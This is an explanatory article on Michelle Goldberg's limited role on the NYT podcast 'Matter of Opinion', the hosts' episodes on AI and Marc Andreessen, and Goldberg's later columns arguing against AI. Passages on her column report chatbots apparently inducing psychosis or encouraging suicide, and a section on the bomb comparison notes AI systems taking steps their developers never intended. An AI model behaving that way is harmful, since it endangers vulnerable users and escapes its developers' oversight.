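# Michelle Goldberg, the Podcast "Matter of Opinion" and the Debate over AI

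## Who hosted "Matter of Opinion" and when Michelle Goldberg appeared

*Matter of Opinion* was a weekly discussion podcast from the Opinion section of The New York Times. It ran from May 2023 to early 2025, and its original hosts were Michelle Cottle, Ross Douthat, Carlos Lozada and Lydia Polgreen. Michelle Goldberg, a Times columnist, was an occasional guest. She contributed to four episodes, all in 2024 and all about American electoral politics or Donald Trump's criminal trial. No published episode description mentions Goldberg discussing artificial intelligence (AI). The hosts discussed AI and the tech industry in several episodes without her. Goldberg made her case against AI in a newspaper column in December 2025, more than nine months after the hosts' last episode together.

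Goldberg was born in Buffalo, New York, in 1975 and became an opinion columnist at the Times in September 2017. Before that she wrote for Salon, The American Prospect, The Daily Beast, The Nation and Slate. She has written three books, and the first, *Kingdom Coming* (2006), is about Christian nationalism in the United States. Her politics are liberal and feminist, and she strongly criticized Trump's first presidency.

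### The hosts and the format

Each week the four hosts discussed a topic from the news, politics and culture, or their own unpublished work, according to Editor & Publisher's *Introducing 'Matter of Opinion,' a new podcast from New York Times Opinion*. Cottle had covered Washington since the Clinton administration and sat on the Times editorial board. Douthat, a conservative who writes about religion as much as politics, had been a columnist at the paper since 2009. Lozada and Polgreen became columnists there in 2022. Lozada came from The Washington Post, where he was a book critic and won a Pulitzer Prize for criticism. Polgreen had spent a decade as a Times foreign correspondent and then edited HuffPost.

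Most episodes lasted between 30 and 45 minutes. In a lighter segment called "hot and cold," a host praised or complained about something unrelated to the week's subject. Other Times columnists often joined, especially when a host was travelling or on leave. David French took part in at least seven discussions and Jamelle Bouie in at least five, so Goldberg's handful of appearances was not unusual for a colleague.

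The first episode came out on 11 May 2023 and dealt with revelations about the Supreme Court justice Clarence Thomas, according to the episode description in The New York Times' *Interesting Times with Ross Douthat* listing. The line-up of four hosts lasted until the autumn of 2024. Polgreen still led an episode on 11 October, but on 8 November she was welcomed back in the episode description as "our old friend", which suggests she was by then a guest. By January 2025 the standing description of The New York Times' *Matter of Opinion* listed only Cottle, Douthat and Lozada.

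The remaining hosts met for the last time on 28 February 2025, when they answered listeners' questions and looked ahead to a new show. Douthat had already used the podcast's feed for long interviews with the investor Marc Andreessen on 17 January and Steve Bannon, Trump's former chief strategist, on 31 January. A third, with the conservative activist Christopher Rufo, followed on 7 March. Strasser (2025) pointed to these three interviews in *A New Podcast From Opinion*, which announced *Interesting Times with Ross Douthat*. The new show debuted on 10 April 2025.

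*Interesting Times* took over the *Matter of Opinion* feed, so podcast directories now show the old episodes under the new name. Goldberg's contributions from 2024 can appear on a page headed "Interesting Times with Ross Douthat", a programme that did not exist when she recorded them.

### Goldberg's appearances

Goldberg's first contribution to the podcast was an audio essay of just under nine minutes, released on 24 May 2024 while the hosts were off for the Memorial Day weekend. She considered what Robert F. Kennedy Jr.'s presidential campaign could mean for Joe Biden and Donald Trump.

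A week later, on 31 May, she took part in a panel on the guilty verdict in Trump's New York hush-money trial. Polgreen was covering the election in South Africa, Douthat was on parental leave and Cottle was reporting from Colorado, so Lozada handed the episode over to Goldberg, French and Patrick Healy, the deputy Opinion editor. For 28 minutes they discussed the 34 guilty counts, whether Trump would face jail time and how the verdict would affect the election. The episode appears under two titles, "If We Think There's a Trump Cult Already …" and "How Many Americans Will Rationalize Voting For a Felon?", so it could easily be counted twice.

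Goldberg first joined the hosts for a conversation on 9 August 2024, in The New York Times' *Tim Walz Is Vibing*. She, Cottle and Douthat debated Kamala Harris's choice of Walz, the governor of Minnesota, as her running mate, and how Trump and JD Vance might regain their lead. The show notes recommend a column in which Goldberg argued that the enthusiasm for Harris was real.

The fourth contribution was *The Divisions Roiling Beneath the Democratic Party's Joyful Exterior*, which The New York Times published on 11 October 2024. Polgreen presented it, joined by Goldberg and Bouie. Democrats had set aside their differences that summer to unite behind Harris, and the three columnists discussed whether this temporary unity was good or bad for the party's future. It ran for 48 minutes, the longest of the four.

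Together these episodes run a little over two hours. Goldberg talked with any of the regular hosts in only two of them, and with Douthat in only one, the Walz episode. According to the published record, that discussion of a vice-presidential pick was the only time the two sparred on *Matter of Opinion*.

Two other entries could inflate the count. On 7 April 2025, after the hosts had finished, the feed replayed a discussion of Trump's first 50 days with Goldberg, Healy and the writer Frank Bruni. According to the episode list of The New York Times' *Matter of Opinion*, this episode first aired on 12 March on another Times podcast, *The Opinions*. The notes for the 26 July 2024 episode name Goldberg because the hosts cited a discussion between her and three other columnists about the Democrats' rush to Harris, but the speakers on the episode were Douthat, Polgreen and Lozada.

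### Two Michelles and an older podcast

The most obvious reason to mistake Goldberg for a host is that she shares a first name with Michelle Cottle, who was one. When the feed carried Goldberg's essay on Kennedy, the show notes introduced her as "NYT Opinion's other Michelle", a joke that relies on listeners already knowing Cottle.

The show notes generally refer to the hosts by first name alone, so "Michelle" without a surname means Cottle, even when Goldberg is present. In the notes to the Walz episode, "Michelle Goldberg joins Michelle and Ross", and a later sentence calls the guest "Goldberg". The two are easier to confuse in the notes to the panel on the Trump verdict, where the Michelle who is away "reporting from a saloon in Colorado" is Cottle and the Michelle who speaks in the episode is Goldberg. Transcripts and summaries of the episodes on technology require the same care. Unless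 the source gives Goldberg's surname, a remark by "Michelle" on *Matter of Opinion* is almost certainly Cottle's.

Another, better excuse for the mistake is that Goldberg and Douthat regularly argued with each other on an earlier Times podcast, *The Argument*. The paper launched it in 2018 as a programme of civil disagreement among its columnists, and Goldberg appeared on it from that year until 2021. Much of the ideological conflict on the show was between her and Douthat. Radio Ink's *The Argument Gets New Host In 2021* reported that the Times then hired Jane Coaston of Vox to host the show, with a rotating cast of debaters. Kathleen Kingsbury, the Opinion editor, told Nieman Lab that Douthat and Goldberg would still be "a regular presence", but they last appeared on it together in February 2021, when each reflected on how the other's arguments had influenced them.

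That was more than two years before *Matter of Opinion* began, but the two programmes overlap in at least one directory. Its listing for The New York Times' *The Argument* still credits Coaston as host, but the newest entries are *Matter of Opinion* episodes, the latest from 18 October 2024. The listing has 297 episodes, compared with 105 in a directory of *Matter of Opinion* alone. The most likely explanation is that the Times sent the new show to the old show's subscribers. If so, someone who subscribed in 2019 to hear Goldberg and Douthat would have automatically received the new show, which had Douthat and a different co-host named Michelle.

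### How complete the record is

The episode lists for *Matter of Opinion*'s run are nearly complete, so an entire unlisted episode with Goldberg is unlikely. The New York Times list under the *Interesting Times* name runs from a trailer on 10 May 2023 to 20 September 2024, with an entry for almost every week. The *Matter of Opinion* list runs from May 2024 to 7 April 2025. A separate list from the podcast directory Chartable covers late June to mid-November 2024 and includes the same August and October episodes with Goldberg, but no other episodes with her. After 11 October 2024, she does not appear again until the replayed discussion of April 2025.

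Coverage of the successor programme, *Interesting Times*, is less complete. Douthat left the Times in the summer of 2026 to become a correspondent on the CBS programme *60 Minutes*, as Deseret News (2026) reported, and presented his final episode on 13 August. The Times has since used guest hosts while it prepares a relaunch. Show notes from The New York Times for 13 August to 19 November 2026 name, among others, the legal journalist Sarah Isgur, the economist Tyler Cowen and the commentator Kmele Foster. Three of these autumn episodes were about AI, and Goldberg was neither host nor guest in any of them. The lists do not cover April 2025 to early August 2026, which was most of Douthat's run, so Goldberg may have appeared on *Interesting Times* in those months, though not on *Matter of Opinion*.

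A second limit is that show notes are brief. They give an episode's subject and usually its speakers, in a paragraph or two, for a conversation that may last three quarters of an hour, so they cannot rule out a passing remark. There are hints that technology came up in two of Goldberg's episodes. The notes to the October 2024 discussion recommend "Silicon Valley, the New Lobbying Monster", an article by Charles Duhigg in The New Yorker, so one of the three speakers probably mentioned the tech industry's political influence. The notes don't indicate who did, or whether AI was part of it.

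The other hint is in the Walz episode, where Goldberg recommended *Sunny*, an Apple TV+ drama about an American woman in Japan and her household robot. She may well have said something about the robot. Recommending a television series is very different from debating AI policy, but it is the closest link to AI in the show notes that involves her by name. According to the notes, full transcripts of both episodes will be available on the Times website, and searching them would show whether Goldberg mentioned AI in either conversation.

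## What the hosts said about AI and the tech industry

The hosts discussed AI in July 2023, just after the film *Oppenheimer* came out, and returned to technology twice that autumn. In January 2025 Douthat interviewed Marc Andreessen, the investor whose manifesto they had discussed 15 months earlier. The show notes for the three 2023 episodes rarely record which host argued what, so they don't show how the four divided over AI. The Andreessen interview is better documented because other websites have republished passages of the Times transcript.

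### The atomic bomb and AI

New York Times Opinion published the hosts' episode *‘Oppenheimer’ and the Siren Song of World-Ending Technology* on 26 July 2023, five days after Christopher Nolan's film about J. Robert Oppenheimer opened. Oppenheimer was the physicist who led the laboratory that designed the first atomic bombs. According to the show notes, the hosts discussed whether history should see him as a "naïve martyr or crybaby", and whether AI gives people more reason to fear nuclear weapons. President Truman had called Oppenheimer a crybaby after the physicist said he had blood on his hands.

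The episode mentions works with different views of the atomic bomb. Paul Fussell, a young infantry officer in 1945, argued in "Thank God for the Atom Bomb" that it spared soldiers like him an invasion of Japan. John Hersey's *Hiroshima* follows six survivors of the bombing. The notes also recommend "Our Oppenheimer Moment", a Times essay on AI weapons by Alexander Karp, who runs the defence software company Palantir. Karp argued that the United States should keep developing military AI because its adversaries would not stop to debate it.

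There are two separate worries here. One is that AI could make existing nuclear weapons more dangerous, for example by giving commanders false warnings or less time to decide. The other, which the episode's title suggests, is that AI is itself an invention like the bomb. Goldberg later made a bomb comparison of her own. The usual argument goes roughly like this:

1. Scientists realize that a very powerful technology is possible and fear that an enemy will build it first. In 1939 the enemy was Nazi Germany.
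2. They build it themselves, hoping that it will do good in the right hands. Oppenheimer hoped that the bomb would end all wars.
3. Once it works, they lose their say over its use. Some 70 scientists on the bomb project signed a petition urging restraint in July 1945, but it did not reach Truman before the bombing of Hiroshima.
4. Rivals catch up. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949, and an arms race followed.
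5. AI developers are still near the start of this sequence, so governments should agree on limits now, while it is easier.

The first two steps fit AI fairly well. Some AI companies say their technology is dangerous and that careful people should build it before careless people do. But Karp's essay shows that the same history can support the opposite conclusion. Someone who thinks the race is unavoidable will conclude from step 1 that their own side should win it.

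The later steps fit less well. A government built the bomb, whereas private companies build most advanced AI and sell it to the public, so there is no single moment when the inventors hand it over to a president. Bombs also need enriched uranium or plutonium, which are hard to produce and which inspectors can count, while anyone who has a finished AI model can copy the file. Training the largest models is closer to the nuclear case, since it takes huge numbers of specialized chips. Limits on AI would also mean giving up more than limits on warheads, because AI, unlike a warhead, has many ordinary uses.

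Comparing AI to a bomb may understate the danger in one respect, because an AI system can take steps its developers never intended, while a bomb does nothing until somebody uses it. In July 2023 that was mostly a worry about the future, since chatbots could do little without supervision. Since then METR, an organization that tests AI models, has found that the length of the tasks models can complete on their own is rising fast.

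A writer for the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2023) had a different complaint. The writer had listened that week to four Times journalists discussing the film, almost certainly in this episode, and found the conversation lively. But the journalists discussed the dangers of AI properly and spent little time on the threat from nuclear weapons, seeming to take the weapons' power to end the world for granted. If that description is fair, the hosts were more interested in the bomb as a lesson about AI than in the thousands of warheads that still exist.

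### Technology and work

On 22 September 2023 the hosts discussed work. The United States had seen more than 275 strikes that year, and nearly 13,000 members of the United Auto Workers had joined the picket line the week before, according to the notes for New York Times Opinion's *Work*. The hosts considered how a changing economy and "technological innovations" were complicating relations between workers and employers. Polgreen spoke from experience as a boss in labor negotiations. Douthat asked how little work the Times should pay him to do. The notes do not mention AI, so the episode is weak evidence of what any host thought about AI and jobs. A month later the hosts discussed a manifesto that made very confident claims on that subject.

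### The "Techno-Optimist Manifesto"

Marc Andreessen co-founded Netscape, which made the first widely used web browser, and later the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (Andreessen, 2023), published on 16 October, argues for techno-optimism, the view that faster technological progress is the main source of human welfare and should meet few restraints. The hosts discussed it on 27 October in *Does Society Really Need More Elon Musks?* (New York Times Opinion, 2023), an episode that also covered Musk. They asked whether technology and the people who make it would lead to a better future or a worse one.

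The manifesto mattered partly because politicians were listening to its author, Marc Andreessen. Axios' *Civilization depends on more AI, Marc Andreessen says* (2023) reported that Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, was one of them, and that Andreessen would be a star guest at Schumer's AI forum on 24 October.

Andreessen's case against slowing AI starts with economic growth, which he says has three sources: population, natural resources and technology. He argues that only technology can keep growth going forever, because populations in rich countries are shrinking and resources are limited. Intelligence drives technology, and AI adds to the supply of intelligence, which in his view makes it "a universal problem solver". It could prevent deaths from common causes, such as car crashes, pandemics and wartime friendly fire. He concludes that any slowdown would cause deaths, which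 he calls "a form of murder".

Andreessen does not take seriously the objection that AI itself might kill people. The manifesto lists "existential risk" with "sustainability" and "tech ethics" as names for what he calls a six-decade "demoralization campaign" against technology. He also attacks the Precautionary Principle, the idea that society should hold back a new technology that might do serious harm, even if the evidence is uncertain. He says it "would have prevented virtually all progress since man first harnessed fire".

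Andreessen's main example is nuclear power. President Nixon wanted 1,000 nuclear plants by 2000, and Andreessen thinks the failure to build them was perhaps the worst mistake in Western society in his lifetime. He concludes that people were too frightened of a useful technology, which is a very different lesson from the one in the bomb comparison. He dismisses Oppenheimer, Frankenstein and the Terminator as updated versions of the myth of Prometheus, who stole fire from the gods. Hagy (2023) devoted an article to that line, *Marc Andreessen’s ‘Techno-Optimist Manifesto’ says the myth of Frankenstein*. The hosts had already mentioned *American Prometheus*, the biography behind Nolan's film, in July.

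Fortune (2023) objected within a day that the manifesto counts only the lives AI might save, and asked about those it could "just as theoretically end". Even a small risk of catastrophe could outweigh the lives saved. As a rough calculation, suppose that AI would save a million lives a year, so that a one-year delay would lead to a million deaths. Suppose also that the delay would lower the chance of a disaster that kills all eight billion people on Earth. If it lowered that chance by one in 8,000, or 0.0125 percentage points, the delay would on average prevent as many deaths as it caused.

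These numbers are invented, but they illustrate why an opponent of delay has to argue either that the risk is tiny or that waiting would not reduce it. Andreessen could have made a decent case that waiting would not help. If American companies slowed down and Chinese ones did not, the danger might stay the same or grow. He comes close to this argument when he warns in the manifesto that technologically weak democracies lose to autocratic rivals, but he does not apply the point to the risk from AI.

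Fortune also accused Andreessen of attacking straw men, and asked whether anyone was seriously calling for slower AI in science and medicine. It acknowledged that a few people saw nothing good in the technology, including Meredith Whittaker, the president of the messaging service Signal, who believed that generative AI had no positive use. Other critics wanted a narrower slowdown. In March 2023, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter, signed by Musk, that asked AI labs to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Such a pause would not have affected existing medical AI, but Andreessen treats it the same way as a total ban in his claim about "any deceleration".

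Andreessen bases his argument about jobs on comparative advantage, David Ricardo's idea that trade is worthwhile even with someone who is worse at everything. For example, a lawyer who types faster than any secretary should still hire one, because typing takes time away from legal work. Andreessen concludes that a properly free market "guarantees high employment regardless of the level of technology".

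The principle suggests that people will have something useful to do as long as machines are scarce, but it does not guarantee good pay. If a company can run another copy of an AI system for a dollar an hour, it has no reason to pay a person much more than that for the same work. Andreessen replies that wages follow productivity, that technology raises productivity, and that 300 years of history prove it. That history is real evidence, but most earlier machines replaced people at particular tasks and left other tasks for them to move to, and a "universal problem solver" might not. Andreessen also rejects a universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, because he thinks it would turn people into "zoo animals".

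Elizabeth Kolbert's *Under a White Sky*, one of the works mentioned in the episode, is about people who try to repair environmental damage that earlier human interventions caused. Andreessen believes that more technology can solve any material problem, including those that technology creates. Kolbert's cases show why someone might doubt that, or at least expect each solution to bring a new problem. The show notes do not record which hosts sided with Kolbert, or whether any of them defended Andreessen.

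The manifesto has outlived the podcast. On 1 January 2026 Andreessen's firm reposted a conversation about it between Horowitz and Andreessen (2023).

### Andreessen on Silicon Valley's move to the right

In July 2024 Andreessen and his business partner Ben Horowitz endorsed Trump on their own podcast, joining a growing list of tech investors that included Peter Thiel and David Sacks (Fortune, 2024). In an hour-long interview on 17 January 2025, three days before Trump returned to office, Douthat asked Andreessen to explain the shift. Andreessen largely blamed Democrats, as the episode's title, *How Democrats Drove Silicon Valley Into Trump’s Arms* (New York Times Opinion, 2025), suggests.

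Andreessen described himself as a farm boy from Wisconsin who owed his start partly to the federal government. In an excerpt posted by the forum user mahatmakanejeeves (2025), he recalled the "incredible influx" of federal money for supercomputers at the University of Illinois, where he studied. He credited Al Gore with leading that effort in the Senate.

For years Andreessen supported Democrats under an unwritten arrangement he called "the Deal". Founders could get rich, give their money away and back liberal causes, and in return society would admire them. TNI's *The Rise of the Techno-Tyrants*, which is critical of Andreessen, adds that the arrangement made sense for the industry because Bill Clinton, Al Gore and Barack Obama were all friendly to it.

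Andreessen said the Deal broke down in two ways. First, he said, young employees inside the companies "turned on capitalism" and became "some version of radical Marxist", which he connected with the rise of Bernie Sanders. In a post with the same title as the interview, *How Democrats Drove Silicon Valley Into Trump’s Arms*, a blogger who had lived through the same years remembered them as a moral awakening. The blogger doubted that Andreessen had ever met a radical Marxist, since Sanders "just wants universal healthcare and well-enforced antitrust rules".

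The second was the Biden administration. Mind Matters' *Marc Andreessen on how Silicon Valley culture is changing* reproduces this part of the transcript at length. Andreessen accused officials of threatening executives and running a "terror campaign" against cryptocurrency companies. He said the government had been "ramping up a similar campaign to try to kill A.I.", and that this threat had pushed him and his colleagues into politics.

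Douthat questioned that claim. He said the administration would say that it wanted America to lead the world in AI while keeping a potentially world-altering technology from its enemies, and he asked what was wrong with that. Andreessen laughed and said that Douthat's version "would be great compared to what we actually got". But he again began his answer with cryptocurrency, saying that banks had cut off founders and their families and that regulators sued companies without ever defining the rules. He also complained about Wells notices, in which staff of the Securities and Exchange Commission warn a company that they plan to recommend charges, and called them "basically a death sentence". He saw all this as the beginning of what officials would do to AI.

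His direct evidence about AI was a May 2024 meeting that he and Horowitz had with senior White House staff. By his account, the officials said that two or three large companies would control AI under close government direction and that there would be no start-ups. When the two investors objected that nobody could ban open-source AI, which is "just math and code on the internet", the officials answered that the government had classified whole areas of physics during the Cold War and could do so again.

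If the officials did say this, they meant the bomb comparison seriously, and Andreessen's objection addresses the weakest part of it. The United States could keep bomb designs secret for a time because few people had them, and a design is little use without uranium or plutonium. Researchers had already published many of the methods behind modern AI, and anyone could download capable models.

Andreessen did not name the officials in that passage, and his story is limited evidence of a plan. Published policy was inconsistent with such a plan. In July 2024, two weeks after he endorsed Trump, the Commerce Department's National Telecommunications and Information Administration advised the government to monitor open models but not to restrict them for the time being. A few officials may have made a real threat to him that never became policy.

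In Democracy Now!'s *Tech's Rightward Drift*, the researcher Becca Lewis agrees with Andreessen that stricter regulation under Biden caused the break with the Democrats. But she thinks Silicon Valley had always had a reactionary side, and that its leaders embraced Trump in the hope of deregulation, offering money and praise in exchange for friendly policies. Andreessen describes the move as self-defence. The two accounts are partly compatible, since an investor can sincerely feel persecuted by rules that also cost money.

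The journalist Gary Legum harshly criticized both Douthat and Andreessen in an article that mahatmakanejeeves also posted. But he noticed that by the end Douthat seemed incredulous at how little Andreessen understood voters' reliance on the federal government.

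## Goldberg's case against AI

Goldberg makes her fullest argument against AI in a column that the Times ran in late December 2025 as "An Anti-A.I. Movement Is Coming. Which Party Will Lead It?" Other newspapers reprinted it under different headlines. In *Which party will lead the fight to rein in AI?*, Goldberg (2025) argues that AI is degrading much of what makes life worth living and asks which party will speak for people who want to restrict it.

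Goldberg opens with Matt Walsh, a right-wing commentator with whom she disagrees "about basically everything". Walsh posted in November that society was "sleepwalking into a dystopia", and asked whether people would simply let AI take everything from them. Goldberg says the post precisely sums up her view. Her agreement with Walsh sets up the later point that opinion on AI does not follow party lines.

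### What AI is ruining

Goldberg grants that AI has beneficial uses, especially in medicine, where it may be better than people at spotting localized cancers in scans. Andreessen starts from benefits like these and holds that any delay causes deaths. Goldberg gives the benefits one sentence before turning to the harms, in what she calls a "very partial accounting".

Goldberg begins with education, where she describes AI as a "dubious teaching aid" used by teachers and a "plagiarism machine" outside the classroom. In the arts, she argues, it threatens artists' livelihoods and the humanity of their work. Her example is an AI country musician who topped a Billboard chart in 2025, probably Breaking Rust, which led a chart of paid country downloads that November. Few people still buy downloads, so a few thousand sales were enough to top the chart, and the example is weaker evidence of public taste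 than it seems.

Goldberg calls AI's effect on employment, including the misery of looking for work in a job market clogged with AI, "already bad" and "likely to get worse". She also argues that slop videos are warping people's shared sense of reality, and that data centres damage the environment and raise electricity prices. Chatbots, she writes, "appear to be inducing psychosis in some users" and have in extreme cases encouraged suicide. She adds that AI allows governments and companies to watch people on an enormous scale.

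Goldberg gives most of these harms a clause or two and little evidence. That is normal for a short column, but it puts strong and weak claims side by side. Nobody seriously doubts that students use chatbots to cheat. It is much harder to establish that a chatbot caused someone's psychosis, since the person may already have been ill, and Goldberg allows for that by writing "appear to be".

She then asks what people get in return. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote in June 2025 that "the rate of new wonders being achieved will be immense". He suggested that by 2035 the world might solve high-energy physics one year and begin colonizing space the next. Goldberg points out that two of the most prominent innovations OpenAI announced for ChatGPT in 2025 were custom porn and in-app shopping.

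This is a good joke and a fair complaint about the company's priorities, but it compares a forecast for 2035 with one year of consumer products. A company can sell shopping tools while doing serious research. Douthat, who complains in The New York Times' *The left need sharper AI politics* about progressives who dismiss AI's potential significance, could reasonably object to this passage, but less so to the rest of the column, which assumes that AI is powerful enough to do great damage.

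### The bomb comparison

Goldberg accepts the obvious objection that people have often dreaded new technologies and later looked foolish. But she argues that in one respect AI has more in common with the nuclear bomb than with the printing press or the assembly line. Its creators "saw its destructive potential from the start" and went ahead because they were desperate to beat their competitors.

As evidence, she cites a 2015 email from Altman to Elon Musk, which she takes from *Empire of AI*, Karen Hao's book about OpenAI. Altman had been thinking about whether anyone could stop humanity from developing AI and wrote that the answer was "almost definitely not". He therefore proposed a "Manhattan Project for A.I.", in which a nonprofit would own the technology and support aggressive government regulation.

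Goldberg's comparison is narrower than the one the hosts raised in their Oppenheimer episode. She focuses on what AI's makers knew and why they continued, and does not claim that AI is as destructive as a bomb or that governments could control it in the same way. If the first printers had warned that their presses might destroy civilization, and had kept building them only because a rival would build them otherwise, their contemporaries would have had a better reason to fear printing.

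The email supports the part about racing quite well. In it, Altman also said it would be good for someone other than Google to develop AI first. His rival was another American company, whereas the scientists of 1939 feared Nazi Germany. That arguably makes Altman's decision harder to excuse, since the US government could have restrained both companies.

The email is weaker support for her list of harms. Altman's main worry in 2015 was machines far more intelligent than people, which he described on his blog that year as probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. The danger AI's makers foresaw was mostly different from the harms Goldberg describes, such as plagiarism and higher electricity bills. She raises existential risk from AI, meaning human extinction or a permanent loss of human control, only indirectly, through the bomb comparison and a poll question.

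Goldberg also uses the email to show how much Altman has changed. In 2025, she writes, he restructured OpenAI into a for-profit company and, like other tech leaders, allied himself with Trump. Her account simplifies the restructuring a little, because OpenAI's nonprofit formally kept control of the new company. She then discloses that the Times is suing OpenAI, the company she criticizes most, for allegedly training chatbots on Times articles without permission.

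### Politicians and the Pennsylvania poll

Trump had recently signed an executive order that attempted to override state AI regulations. A president cannot repeal state laws by executive order, so this one relied on other means, including lawsuits by the Justice Department. But Goldberg argues that AI divides both parties, and her examples support this:

- Ron DeSantis, the Republican governor of Florida, proposed an "AI Bill of Rights". It would require companies to tell consumers when they are dealing with AI, give parents controls over chatbots and limit the use of AI in mental health counselling.
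- Bernie Sanders, an independent senator who sits with the Democrats, suggested a moratorium on building new data centres. "Frankly, I think you've got to slow this process down," he said on CNN.
- Josh Shapiro, the Democratic governor of Pennsylvania, called AI "a game changer". He started a pilot programme to get more state employees using it and made data centres easier to build by simplifying permits.

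Goldberg understands why Shapiro likes the industry. AI companies are very rich, and AI is one of the few parts of the economy that are growing. Amazon alone has announced at least $20 billion of spending on data centres in Pennsylvania, which Shapiro promotes as the largest private investment in the state's history.

The two proposals for restraint address different parts of her list. DeSantis's rules might protect a vulnerable teenager from a chatbot but would not lower anyone's electricity bill. Sanders's moratorium would slow the growth in demand for power, but students could still cheat with the models that already exist. Goldberg endorses neither proposal outright, and her column is clearer about the problems than about which law would fix them.

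Goldberg cites an Emerson College poll of Pennsylvanians, published in early December, as evidence that Shapiro is out of step with voters. Most respondents expected AI to reduce the number of jobs, and pluralities thought it would harm the economy and the environment. Seventy-one percent said AI posed a threat to humanity. Among health care workers, 59% were pessimistic about AI, even though health care is one of the most promising fields for it.

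The health care figure is less reliable than the others, because a statewide poll reaches few people in any one occupation. If it reached 100 health care workers, for example, the margin of error on their answers would be about 10 percentage points. The 71% figure is ambiguous, since respondents who see a threat to humanity could mean extinction, mass unemployment or a decline in human contact.

National polling showed similar views. The Nation (2025) cited an April survey by the Pew Research Center in which 64% of Americans thought AI would lead to fewer jobs, while 43% expected it to harm them and 24% expected it to benefit them. More respondents worried that regulation would not go far enough (58%) than that it would go too far (21%). But voters in the Emerson poll also broadly approved of Shapiro, so in late 2025 a politician could back AI without losing much voter support.

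### The generation that grew up with AI

Goldberg returned to the subject on 18 May 2026, after university students booed speakers who praised AI. *The generation that grew up with AI hates it* describes how graduates at the University of Arizona drowned out Eric Schmidt, former chief executive of Google, when he told them that AI would "touch everything". A week earlier, at the University of Central Florida, someone shouted "AI sucks!" at a property executive who called it the next industrial revolution. In a Times poll, 47% of voters under 30 rated AI "mostly bad", a higher share than in any other age group.

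Her view had not softened, but she now argued that Americans dislike AI more than people elsewhere partly because they do not trust their government to manage it. Stanford researchers had found that, out of 30 countries, Americans had the least faith in their leaders' ability to regulate AI. Bharat Ramamurti, an economic adviser in the Biden White House, told her that the United States lacks the institutions other countries use to manage such changes. He traced this to the weakening of the labour movement since Reagan. Japan uses public money and regulation to encourage companies to make AI complement human workers. In the Nordic countries, workers often have a formal say in how employers use AI and can bargain over accepting it.

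In December Goldberg had written about AI mostly as something to restrain. In May she pointed to countries that adopt it on better terms, noting that Norway had just introduced self-driving buses on public roads. Her main example of a benefit had been cancer scans, but she now wrote about insurers using AI to decide which treatments to cover. She cited a Medicare pilot scheme in which some patients waited weeks longer for procedures. These views are compatible, since reading scans and denying coverage are very different uses of AI.

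*Socialism AI answers the New York Times* (2026), written by the World Socialist Web Site's own AI chatbot, replies to Goldberg's column. It accuses her of identifying a real problem but offering only better regulation, when in its view the question is who owns the technology. It also objects that a moratorium on data centres would not restore any lost jobs, which is true whether or not one accepts its socialism. A moratorium could still slow future losses if a shortage of computing power limited what companies could automate.

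Goldberg appears to have made this argument only in her columns. Her December 2025 New York Times podcast episode, listed alongside the paper's *Tom Friedman's A.I. Nightmare*, was about immigration.

### Is AI costing people jobs?

In May Goldberg cited a count by the Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, of almost 120,000 AI-linked job losses in the United States since the previous year. That is a small number in an economy where employers typically lay off more than 1.5 million people a month. It is also hard to interpret, because a company with weak sales may prefer to tell investors that AI has made workers unnecessary.

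Better evidence comes from comparing jobs that AI can largely do with jobs that it cannot. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), economists at Stanford, found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the most exposed occupations was 19% below that of their peers. The title of their August paper begins "No Widespread Displacement", so they were not describing a general collapse in employment. However, a Statistics Canada study found no broad evidence that AI had substantially reduced hiring, and found that youth hiring had also fallen in jobs with little exposure to AI, according to Head Topics' *StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline* (2026).

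The Canadian result suggests that something other than AI, such as a weak economy, was hurting young workers generally. But the two studies cover different countries, and AI could be hurting some young Americans without having a visible effect in Canada. Goldberg's claim that the effect on employment is "already bad" is too strong for the workforce as a whole. It is more defensible for recent graduates in occupations exposed to AI, and her May column focuses on graduates.

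Her prediction of worse to come depends on forecasts, some of them enormous. The New Republic's *Wedge Issues* cites a warning from the head of the AI company Anthropic that half of all entry-level white-collar jobs could disappear, and a McKinsey estimate that AI could automate 60 to 70% of employees' work activities. The McKinsey figure refers to activities, not jobs. If a machine takes over two-thirds of someone's tasks, the employer may dismiss that person or give them other work.

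### The votes against data centres

Goldberg ended her December column by asking which party would speak in 2026 for people who hate AI's intrusion into their lives, and whether public hostility even mattered given the money behind the industry. The midterm elections on 3 November partly answered both questions.

Voters in 10 states decided 41 local measures on data centres, according to CNBC figures cited in Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). *Voters favored limiting data center development* (Bonatesta, 2026) reports that they favoured limits in 40 of the 41. The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, where voters defeated a review requirement for certain developments. Of the 41 measures, voters approved 27, including five full bans and twelve partial ones.

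This result probably exaggerates the country's hostility, because such measures tend to reach the ballot where residents have already organized against a project. Ohio alone had 21 such measures. *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states* (Trapnell, 2026) also cites a more representative October poll by Bowling Green State University, in which 71% of Ohioans favoured a temporary ban on new data centres.

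How much these votes were about AI is also debatable. Mahoney (2026), in *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects*, emphasizes anger over utility costs and pollution, and someone can oppose a noisy data center nearby while using a chatbot every day. But Brookings' *Data center backlash signals a fight over AI power* (2026) treats these land-use disputes as a proxy for wider anxiety about AI's effect on jobs and daily life. Goldberg lists both motives. In March, Schneier on Security's *As the US Midterms Approach, AI Is Going to Emerge* (2026) suggested that complaints about dignity and authenticity had limited political force, and that a populist argument against powerful institutions suited American politics better. Complaints about electricity bills fit that argument more easily than complaints about an AI country singer.

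The evidence on whether political spending on AI works is mixed. Leading the Future, a political fundraising group backed by tech executives and investors, raised over $100 million to support rapid AI development and lighter regulation. Its first target was Alex Bores, a New York state legislator running for Congress. Weigel (2025), in *Trump's AI agenda sails toward an iceberg of bipartisan populist fury*, thought the attack had helped Bores by drawing attention to him when he was not close to being the frontrunner. Bores lost the Democratic primary in June 2026, according to Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026), but one defeat in a crowded race does not show that the money decided it. Local hostility has clearly mattered, since by July it had blocked or delayed dozens of projects worth billions of dollars, according to Brookings.

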